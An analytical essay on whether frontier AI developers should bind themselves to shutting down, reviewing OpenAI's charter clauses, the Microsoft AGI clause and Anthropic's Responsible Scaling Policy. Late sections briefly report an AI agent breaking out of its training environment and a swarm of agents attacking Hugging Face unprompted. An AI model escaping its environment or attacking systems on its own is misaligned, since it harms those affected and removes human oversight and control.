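# Should a Frontier AI Developer's Charter Commit It to Shutting Down if That Serves Humanity?

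## What would it mean for an AI company to commit to shutting down?

A shutdown commitment is a company's promise that, under conditions it states in advance, it will permanently stop working on the most capable AI systems or close altogether. The idea applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, say they exist to benefit humanity, and both have published warnings about the dangers of the technology they build.

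OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's mission is to see the world safely through the transition to transformative AI. In *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that the company is in a "peculiar position" because it develops AI while believing that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. They call this a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its S-1, the document a company files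 before it first sells shares to the public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the company's founding idea that a company run carefully enough could bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be "if we didn't exist". This bet could fail in several ways. The company's own models might prove impossible to control. Its success might speed up its rivals, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Or a more careful rival might be close to doing the job better. In any of these cases, the company's purpose, unlike that of an ordinary business, would become a reason for it to shut down.

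Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Whether a developer should go further and bind itself beforehand is a harder question, and the answer depends first on company law.

### Directors, stockholders and fiduciary duty

The stockholders of an American corporation own it and elect a board of directors. The directors make the biggest decisions and appoint the chief executive and other officers, who run the business day to day. The law of the state where the founders chose to register the company governs the relations between these groups. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in California but registered in Delaware. Delaware's corporate law applies to companies registered there wherever they operate, as the State of Delaware's *About Delaware’s General Corporation Law* explains.

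Directors manage other people's property, so the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act for those people's benefit. This includes a duty of loyalty, which forbids directors to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe these duties to the company and its stockholders, and the Delaware courts can enforce them. According to the State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths*, those courts give directors a good deal of freedom, even to make risky decisions, as long as they act in good faith. But that freedom is for choosing how to serve the stockholders, and directors have much less freedom to serve somebody else at the stockholders' expense.

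The sale of Twitter to Elon Musk shows how little freedom directors can have to put the public good ahead of stockholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis supposes that Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square. Refusing his offer would still have breached their fiduciary duties, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. Directors of an ordinary corporation who wanted to close a profitable AI business for the good of the world would face a stronger form of the same objection, since their stockholders would lose the business and receive no payment for it.

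A public benefit corporation (PBC) loosens the constraint. It is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than stockholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's board must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a specific public benefit. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed its role as a public square against the price offered for the company.

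However, balancing is a modest requirement. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the directors of a PBC do not owe their primary duty to its mission unless the company writes that into its founding document. A PBC board may weigh humanity's interests against the share price, but the legal form does not require it to put humanity first. There is also little experience to go on, since the few PBCs on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporter that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly", as it would if serving humanity meant closing the company.

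A nonprofit has no stockholders. OpenAI started as one, and its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) describes it as a "non-stock corporation". Board members of a charitable nonprofit cannot take a share of its earnings, as Fortune (2026) notes, and they owe fiduciary duties to the organisation, its mission and the public it serves. Unlike stockholders, the public has no vote and seldom has a lawyer, so a state official represents it. Under Delaware law, the Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and Delaware News (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Since October 2025, OpenAI has combined two of these forms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of a PBC that does the AI work.

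### Two documents called a charter

Proposals to put a shutdown commitment in a company's charter run into an ambiguity, because the word names two quite different documents.

A company's "charter" can mean either of two documents. One is a published statement of the company's principles. The best-known example is the OpenAI Charter of 2018, a page on the company's website introduced as a description of "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". The other is the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. American lawyers also call this the charter, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *What is a certificate of incorporation?* explains. On the cover of Anthropic's S-1, the space for the company's name "as specified in its charter" refers to the certificate. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set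 the state's conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring, uses both senses within a few pages. One paragraph concerns the "OpenAI Charter" on the web, and a later one concerns the "PBC Delaware charter".

The certificate has legal force partly because filing it creates the corporation under the State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*. It also works as a contract. Later stockholders take their shares on the terms already in place, and those terms can limit the board's powers, according to Open Casebook, a free law textbook. Directors and managers cannot change the certificate on their own, because an amendment needs the stockholders' consent, according to DLA Piper's *The incorporation process*.

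The legal effect of a sentence such as "The company will end its frontier work if independent testers find that it cannot control its models" depends on which document contains it. In a published charter, it states an intention. The directors may honour it, but their fiduciary duties stay the same, and the managers can take the page down. In a certificate of incorporation, it would restrict what the directors may do, every investor would have bought shares subject to it, and removing it would require a vote. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 initial public offering, but, as ABC News observes, the motto was not binding on anyone.

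In its published charter, OpenAI declares, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," but a statement on a web page does not create a fiduciary duty. The certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) requires the board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when it deals with safety and security. This provision is narrower than the charter's declaration, but directors could face legal consequences for violating it.

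Anthropic might in principle serve the mission in *Claude's Constitution*, a safe transition for the world, by closing. But the purpose in its certificate, which it repeats in the S-1, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and a closed company cannot develop or maintain AI. A board that wanted to close would have to argue that responsible development includes knowing when to stop, which seems reasonable. The wording of the purpose has changed since 2021, when the stated aim was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Neither version includes a condition for stopping.

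A published charter can also gain some force from a binding document. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed to publish the OpenAI Charter as a description of the principles its PBC will use. A duty to publish principles is weaker than a duty to follow each of them, but it gives the Charter more force than Google's motto ever had.

### From a withheld model to a dissolved company

A developer that wants to limit itself has milder options than closing. They run, from the weakest to the strongest, roughly as follows.

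1. It can withhold a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes.
2. It can pause training. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces.
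3. It can leave frontier work and stay in business. *A Frontier AI Company Should Shut Down*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, floats a version in which a company spends its entire budget on safety research and global coordination until the money runs out.
4. It can hand its resources to a rival, as OpenAI promised in the stop-and-assist clause of its published charter, under which it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to building AGI and start helping it.
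5. It can dissolve. The main proposal of the same forum post is that a frontier developer close its doors and announce that it does not know how to make the technology safe.

The order reflects how much the company gives up and how hard it would be to get back. Withholding and pausing leave everything in place for a restart. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation in 2026 when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run. A shutdown begins when the company gives up frontier work for good, so even a long pause doesn't count as one.

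A more drastic step would not necessarily do more to make everyone else safer. A withheld model stays on the developer's servers, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it. A company that hands its engineers and chips to a rival stops competing but speeds up the rival's work, which helps only if the rival is more careful. A company that dissolves pays its debts, and what remains goes to those with a claim on it, who in a for-profit company are the stockholders. Trained models and data centres are valuable, and if the people winding up the company sell them to the highest bidder, the buyer may continue the work that the company judged too dangerous.

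### The four parts of a commitment

Whichever of these steps a company promises to take, the promise has to specify what triggers it, who decides whether that has happened, what the company must then do, and who can enforce or cancel it.

In AI policy, a commitment to take a specified action when a trigger occurs is called an "if-then commitment". Existential Risk Observatory's *There Is a Solution to AI’s Existential Risk Problem* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who recommended such commitments, which would take effect if a frontier system turns out to have capabilities beyond some red line. The trigger and the action are the easier parts to write down. The forum post challenges people who think that a developer should shut down some day, but not yet, to explain how anyone will know that the conditions have arrived and why they expect the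 company to follow through.

Amodei's remark that Anthropic "would stop" does badly on all four counts, though that is a minor criticism of an aside. The trigger is a change of belief, but there is no test for whether that change has happened. The "we" whose belief must change could mean Amodei, the board or the research staff, who may well disagree with one another. To "stop" might mean ending the training of new models, withdrawing existing ones from sale or closing the firm. No outsider could enforce the remark, and Amodei could retract it at any time.

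OpenAI's undertaking to California about its Safety and Security Committee is far more solid than the previous statement, which might concern the whole company but has no legal mechanism behind it. The undertaking specifies who decides and what they can do: the committee keeps the authority to halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The California Attorney General also secured the Superior Court in San Francisco as the forum for disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. However, no stated condition obliges the committee to halt a release. Halting a release is also the furthest step the undertaking mentions, and it is the mildest form of self-limitation, since it concerns a single product.

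Who can cancel a shutdown commitment deserves as much attention as who can enforce it, because cancellation can make the other terms meaningless. Even a mission-minded company's founding documents usually let investors undo its commitments. Under the original design of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect most of Anthropic's board, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as its lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. If a shutdown clause were open to the same kind of vote, enough investors could remove it. But a clause that nobody could cancel would bind the company even to a badly drafted trigger, and might close a careful developer by mistake while its less careful rivals carried on.

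## What did OpenAI's charter promise, and does the promise still stand?

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research lab and more than a year before Microsoft announced its first investment in it. Most of the Charter describes what OpenAI meant to build and share. In one paragraph, OpenAI worried that the last stretch before AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

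The reasoning behind this stop-and-assist clause is that when two developers are level, each has a reason to skimp on testing, because a month of tests could put it behind. If one drops out and lends its staff and computers to the other, the remaining developer has time for those tests. The clause also fits OpenAI's mission, which the company could fulfil even if it gave up its own attempt. The Charter says OpenAI would try to build safe AGI itself, but would "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to do so.

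### The wording of the clause

The clause is only three sentences long, and almost every phrase in it leaves OpenAI room to decide whether it applies.

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". Presumably the project would have to share the Charter's other aims, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". Few developers would admit to having different aims, so nearly all would qualify by their stated aims, but OpenAI could still judge that none qualifies in practice. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for the military, and that OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War. Two companies that disagree about military work could each sincerely conclude that the other is not value-aligned.

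"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude. A developer can worry a great deal about safety and still train a model it cannot control, so a rival could meet this condition without being any safer than OpenAI.

The words "before we do" limit the clause to a rival that comes close to AGI ahead of OpenAI. The clause would not apply if the two were equally close, although that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

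OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance that the rival's project would succeed within two years. This is the most precise part of the clause, but it is only an example, and somebody has to estimate the chance. The best evidence would be the rival's unreleased models and research plans, which OpenAI cannot normally see, so two honest forecasters could easily put the chance at 30 and 70 per cent.

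OpenAI left everything else to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival has to consent. It might not want the help, or might not trust a competitor's engineers with its research. The two companies would also have to agree on what "stop competing" covers. OpenAI might end its AGI research but keep selling its existing products, or it might hand over its models, chips and staff. They would be negotiating all this when, by OpenAI's own account, time was short.

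The clause therefore outlines two of the four parts that a commitment needs, a trigger and an action, but lacks the other two. OpenAI named nobody to decide whether a project qualifies, so its own leaders decide, and they have the most to lose from saying yes. It also gave nobody the power to enforce the promise or prevent its withdrawal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called on OpenAI to disclose any information about how it would put the clause into practice.

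The clause also covers just one of the situations in which a developer might serve humanity by stopping. If the leading project is careless, OpenAI may keep racing against it. If OpenAI is the leader, the clause doesn't require it to slow down, however dangerous its models become. OpenAI deals with dangers in its own models separately, in its Preparedness Framework.

### Did a rival set off the clause in 2026?

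In March 2026 an argument circulated that OpenAI had already met the sample trigger in its charter and should stop competing. The argument had two premises, according to *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a summary on daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been shortening his forecasts for AGI, which now pointed to about two years, and public rankings of AI models placed OpenAI's flagship GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google.

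The first premise is about whether anyone will build AGI, whereas the clause is about whether one particular project will. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, and that three developers have chances of 25, 20 and 15 per cent of doing so first. AGI within two years is then more likely than not, but no developer has a better-than-even chance of building it first. OpenAI did not say whether "success" means building AGI first. If it includes building AGI second or third, each developer's chance is higher, and a rival might meet the clause's condition. Altman may also have based his forecast on confidence in OpenAI's own research, in which case he would not have expected a rival to build AGI first.

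The rankings are even weaker evidence. A ranking compares available models on tasks or user votes chosen by its makers. It can show that one model is better than another, but not how far either is from outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The lead also passes from one company to another, so a company that treated every lost lead as a trigger would have to hand over its staff and computers even if a rival led for only one quarter.

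Even if a rival was close, OpenAI would still have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. If two companies were ahead, OpenAI would also have to choose between them, because the clause refers to a single project.

So the argument doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI could have rejected a much stronger argument just as easily, and that is a more serious criticism of the clause than the claim that its trigger had already been met.

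### A second set of principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman does not include the stop-and-assist clause or mention the Charter. In the closest passage, under resilience, he expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious safety, alignment or societal problems are solved well enough "before proceeding further with our work".

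This passage is broader than the 2018 clause because unsolved problems would be the reason to wait, so it could apply even if OpenAI were ahead of its rivals. It is also weaker, because Altman writes that OpenAI expects such periods but does not commit it to anything when they come. And he describes a pause after which OpenAI carries on, whereas in the 2018 clause OpenAI accepted that another project might be the one to build AGI.

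There may be a principled reason for the omission. Altman argues in the new document that a few companies could end up with power over the future, and that it would be much better to decentralise that power among people. In a blog post of the same month, which Desmarais quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly, so that nobody has the ring. The stop-and-assist clause has the runner-up help the leader finish, which comes close to concentrating that power in one company. Someone who has come to fear concentrated power more than a race might well reject the clause.

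There is also a commercial reason. Investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion that month, roughly the same as OpenAI, and few companies would volunteer to help a competitor their own size. Altman gives neither explanation, although the same document includes a promise to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

Desmarais's conclusion that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" goes further than the documents do, because leaving a promise out of a new text does not withdraw it from the old one. In August 2026 OpenAI still had the 2018 Charter on its website, including the promise to step aside. OpenAI also has to answer to Delaware and California, which both made the Charter a condition of its 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got", but notes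 that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

OpenAI therefore has two lists of principles, and neither contains a rule for which prevails. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning those on the new list. The 2018 promise probably still stands as a published principle, since OpenAI has neither deleted nor disowned it, but the company now explains its conduct by a list that leaves it out.

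### The mission in OpenAI's tax returns

OpenAI's description of its mission has also changed. As a tax-exempt nonprofit, it has to describe its mission in a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, and points out that the wording has some legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption.

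In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way that seemed most likely to help humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. OpenAI dropped the sentence about openness in its tax return for 2018. In 2021 the goal became a mission "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity, and OpenAI now meant to develop safe AI itself instead of helping the world to do it. In 2022 it added the word "safely" before "benefits humanity". In its return for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence, which gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

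The loss of "safely" attracted the most attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that every earlier return contained the word, but Gioino's list shows it only in those for 2022 and 2023. The earlier returns referred to "safe AI technology" instead, so the 2024 return was the first not to mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, said that OpenAI was putting profits above the safety of its products and that its boards would now be harder to hold to account for safety. OpenAI answered that the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

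OpenAI has a point, because the sentence that remains is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter. The new wording is even better for a shutdown commitment in one way, because a company might ensure that AGI benefits everyone by stepping aside. It could not fulfil a mission to build AI by closing, which is also the difficulty with the purpose in Anthropic's certificate. The more serious loss is the phrase about financial return, which a board could have quoted to anyone who objected to ending profitable work for humanity's sake.

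### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

A contract once limited OpenAI's own business. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI for its nonprofit to govern. According to Not For Private Gain, this left open the possibility of not commercialising AGI at all if that was best for humanity.

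The Charter's definition of AGI would have been very hard to apply in a contract dispute, where large sums depend on a clear test. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly replaced it with a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure, but they have little to do with the reasons for keeping AGI out of commercial hands, since a harmless system might earn far more than a dangerous one. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

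By then the AGI clause had an outside judge and a counterparty with the means to sue, neither of which the stop-and-assist clause has ever had. But Microsoft stood to lose its rights if OpenAI reached AGI, so it had reason to challenge a declaration that came too early and no reason to demand one that was overdue. The clause also only denied Microsoft a claim to AGI, and did not require OpenAI to keep AGI off the market.

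The AGI clause ended in stages. Not For Private Gain dates the main loss to the restructuring of October 2025, after which Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI. On 27 April 2026, a day after OpenAI published its new principles, the companies announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and the phrase is hard to read any other way.

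The two companies were able to remove the clause by agreeing to change their contract, without a court or regulator. Humanity, the nonprofit's beneficiary, was not a party to the contract. A counterparty can enforce a promise, but it can also release the company from it, so it matters a great deal whether the counterparty wants what the promise was meant to protect.

### The statement of November 2026

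OpenAI returned to the subject of limits on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than lose human control of the future by building it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

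Taken literally, this is a promise to give up OpenAI's most ambitious project under a stated condition, and unlike the 2018 clause, it does not depend on a rival being ahead. However, Altman and Brockman also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and the rest of their proposal gives two principles for how to continue. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

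OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. An agreed number would improve on "comes close to building AGI". But Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

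As Constantin notes, the statement does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. The trigger is therefore incomplete and, as in 2018, there is no judge or enforcer. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits".

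That judgment is a little harsh. The second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop where it was. The stop-and-assist clause has no such default, and OpenAI carries on under it until it decides that a rival qualifies. OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes halt work without waiting for others. It says it suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of the closed environment in which it was training, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". It gives this as a reason for shared rules, since cautious developers fall behind without them, whereas in 2018 it was willing to promise, on its own, to let another project win.

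## What have Anthropic and other developers promised about stopping?

Anthropic's best-known promise about stopping concerned its own models, unlike OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, which concerned a rival's project. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed training its next model anyway. Neither the promise nor the delay involved shutting down the company.

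### "Responsibly develop and maintain"

The public benefit named in Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions kept the first half but changed the aim to "the long term benefit of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who read copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) quotes the new aim as it stood after an amendment in September 2026, and Anthropic restated it that October in the S-1 for its stock market debut.

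The wording describes an activity and its purpose, and it can reasonably be read in two ways. One reading leaves room to stop, just as a surgeon hired to operate responsibly, for the patient's benefit, may decide not to operate. But a stockholder could argue that Anthropic chose developing AI as its public benefit, so "responsibly" governs how the company develops AI, not whether it does.

The word "maintain" makes a partial shutdown easier to defend than a complete one. A company that trained no new models but kept its existing ones running and secure would still be maintaining advanced AI. The change of aim since 2021 also helps a little. The new phrase "long term" lets a board give up gains now for safety later, whereas the old phrase "technological improvement" made progress part of the benefit.

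However, the purpose does not require Anthropic to stop. The certificate states the purpose without defining "responsibly", and the directors must balance it with two other interests. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. That leeway protects directors who carry on as much as it would protect directors who stopped in good faith.

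Stopping would also contradict what Anthropic told its investors. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic presents its business as built on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### The pause promise of 2023

Anthropic's promise to pause appeared in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework it first published on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need a stricter level, with stronger protection against misuse and theft.

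Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it became able to train models before it could provide the safeguards they required. It called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's safety proposals.

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic warned that the higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs, because affirmative evidence that a model is safe was "generally not possible today". A pause could therefore have lasted until that research succeeded. A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen the limits substantially in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if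 another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

Even so, the core of the promise lasted until 2026. In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

The main weakness of the arrangement was that Anthropic wrote the standards it had to meet. It defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined, so nobody could have said what would end a pause at those levels. It could also edit the levels it had defined. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level's safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and perhaps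 it was, but a developer that can edit its own standards can weaken one that proves hard to meet instead of pausing.

Anthropic also judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of AI research ability that called for new safeguards. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like.

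Some observers never expected Anthropic to keep the promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* thought the company was unlikely to pause and wait for its safety measures to become good enough, regardless of how people had interpreted its language.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

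Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on every developer, not just one. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

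In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three other difficulties. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. The third was that one company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

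The ambiguity is a weaker reason than it looks. By its own account, Anthropic had adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution in doubtful cases, so uncertainty had not prevented it from keeping its promise. But uncertainty had spoiled the hope that crossing a threshold would prompt governments and rivals to act as well.

The third difficulty is more awkward, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. If Anthropic expected to be unable to implement the higher safeguards, it removed the promise before it would have had to keep it. Semafor reports that a board member defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that he would want to be free once he heard the Sirens.

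Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made this change. It considered defining the fourth and fifth levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and explained the change publicly. The old policy also had some benefits. Anthropic says that having to comply with it led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

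Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise, since it had always called the policy a living document and has not acknowledged ever training a model after the trigger was met. But that distinction is little comfort to anyone who was relying on the promise, because Anthropic gave it up when keeping it looked likely to require a large sacrifice.

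### The conditions that replaced it

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. If a rival merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match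 it but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no lead to give up, and a single reckless rival releases it from the second promise. This is also the most likely case. Amodei writes in his November essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym, that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause does not cover a tie either.

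In a close race, Anthropic relies on disclosure and internal approval instead. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create. Anthropic could therefore report that its own model is dangerous and keep developing it, on the ground that stopping would change little.

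Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. When the argument from other companies' models plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust a real check in the cases where Anthropic would be continuing despite the danger. The check is not secure, however, because the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without its consent, although the trust elects most of the board.

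Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its log of changes, version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", even where the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.2, later the same month, let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, dated 8 July, still lists the appendix on competitors in its table of contents. The clarification in version 3.1 matters least in law of these changes, since a company may always pause if its directors judge it right, but it described what Anthropic would do that autumn.

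### A delay that no rule required

By September 2026 Amodei had come to think that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

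He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, which was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own beyond giving evaluators this access.

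In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had, and it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

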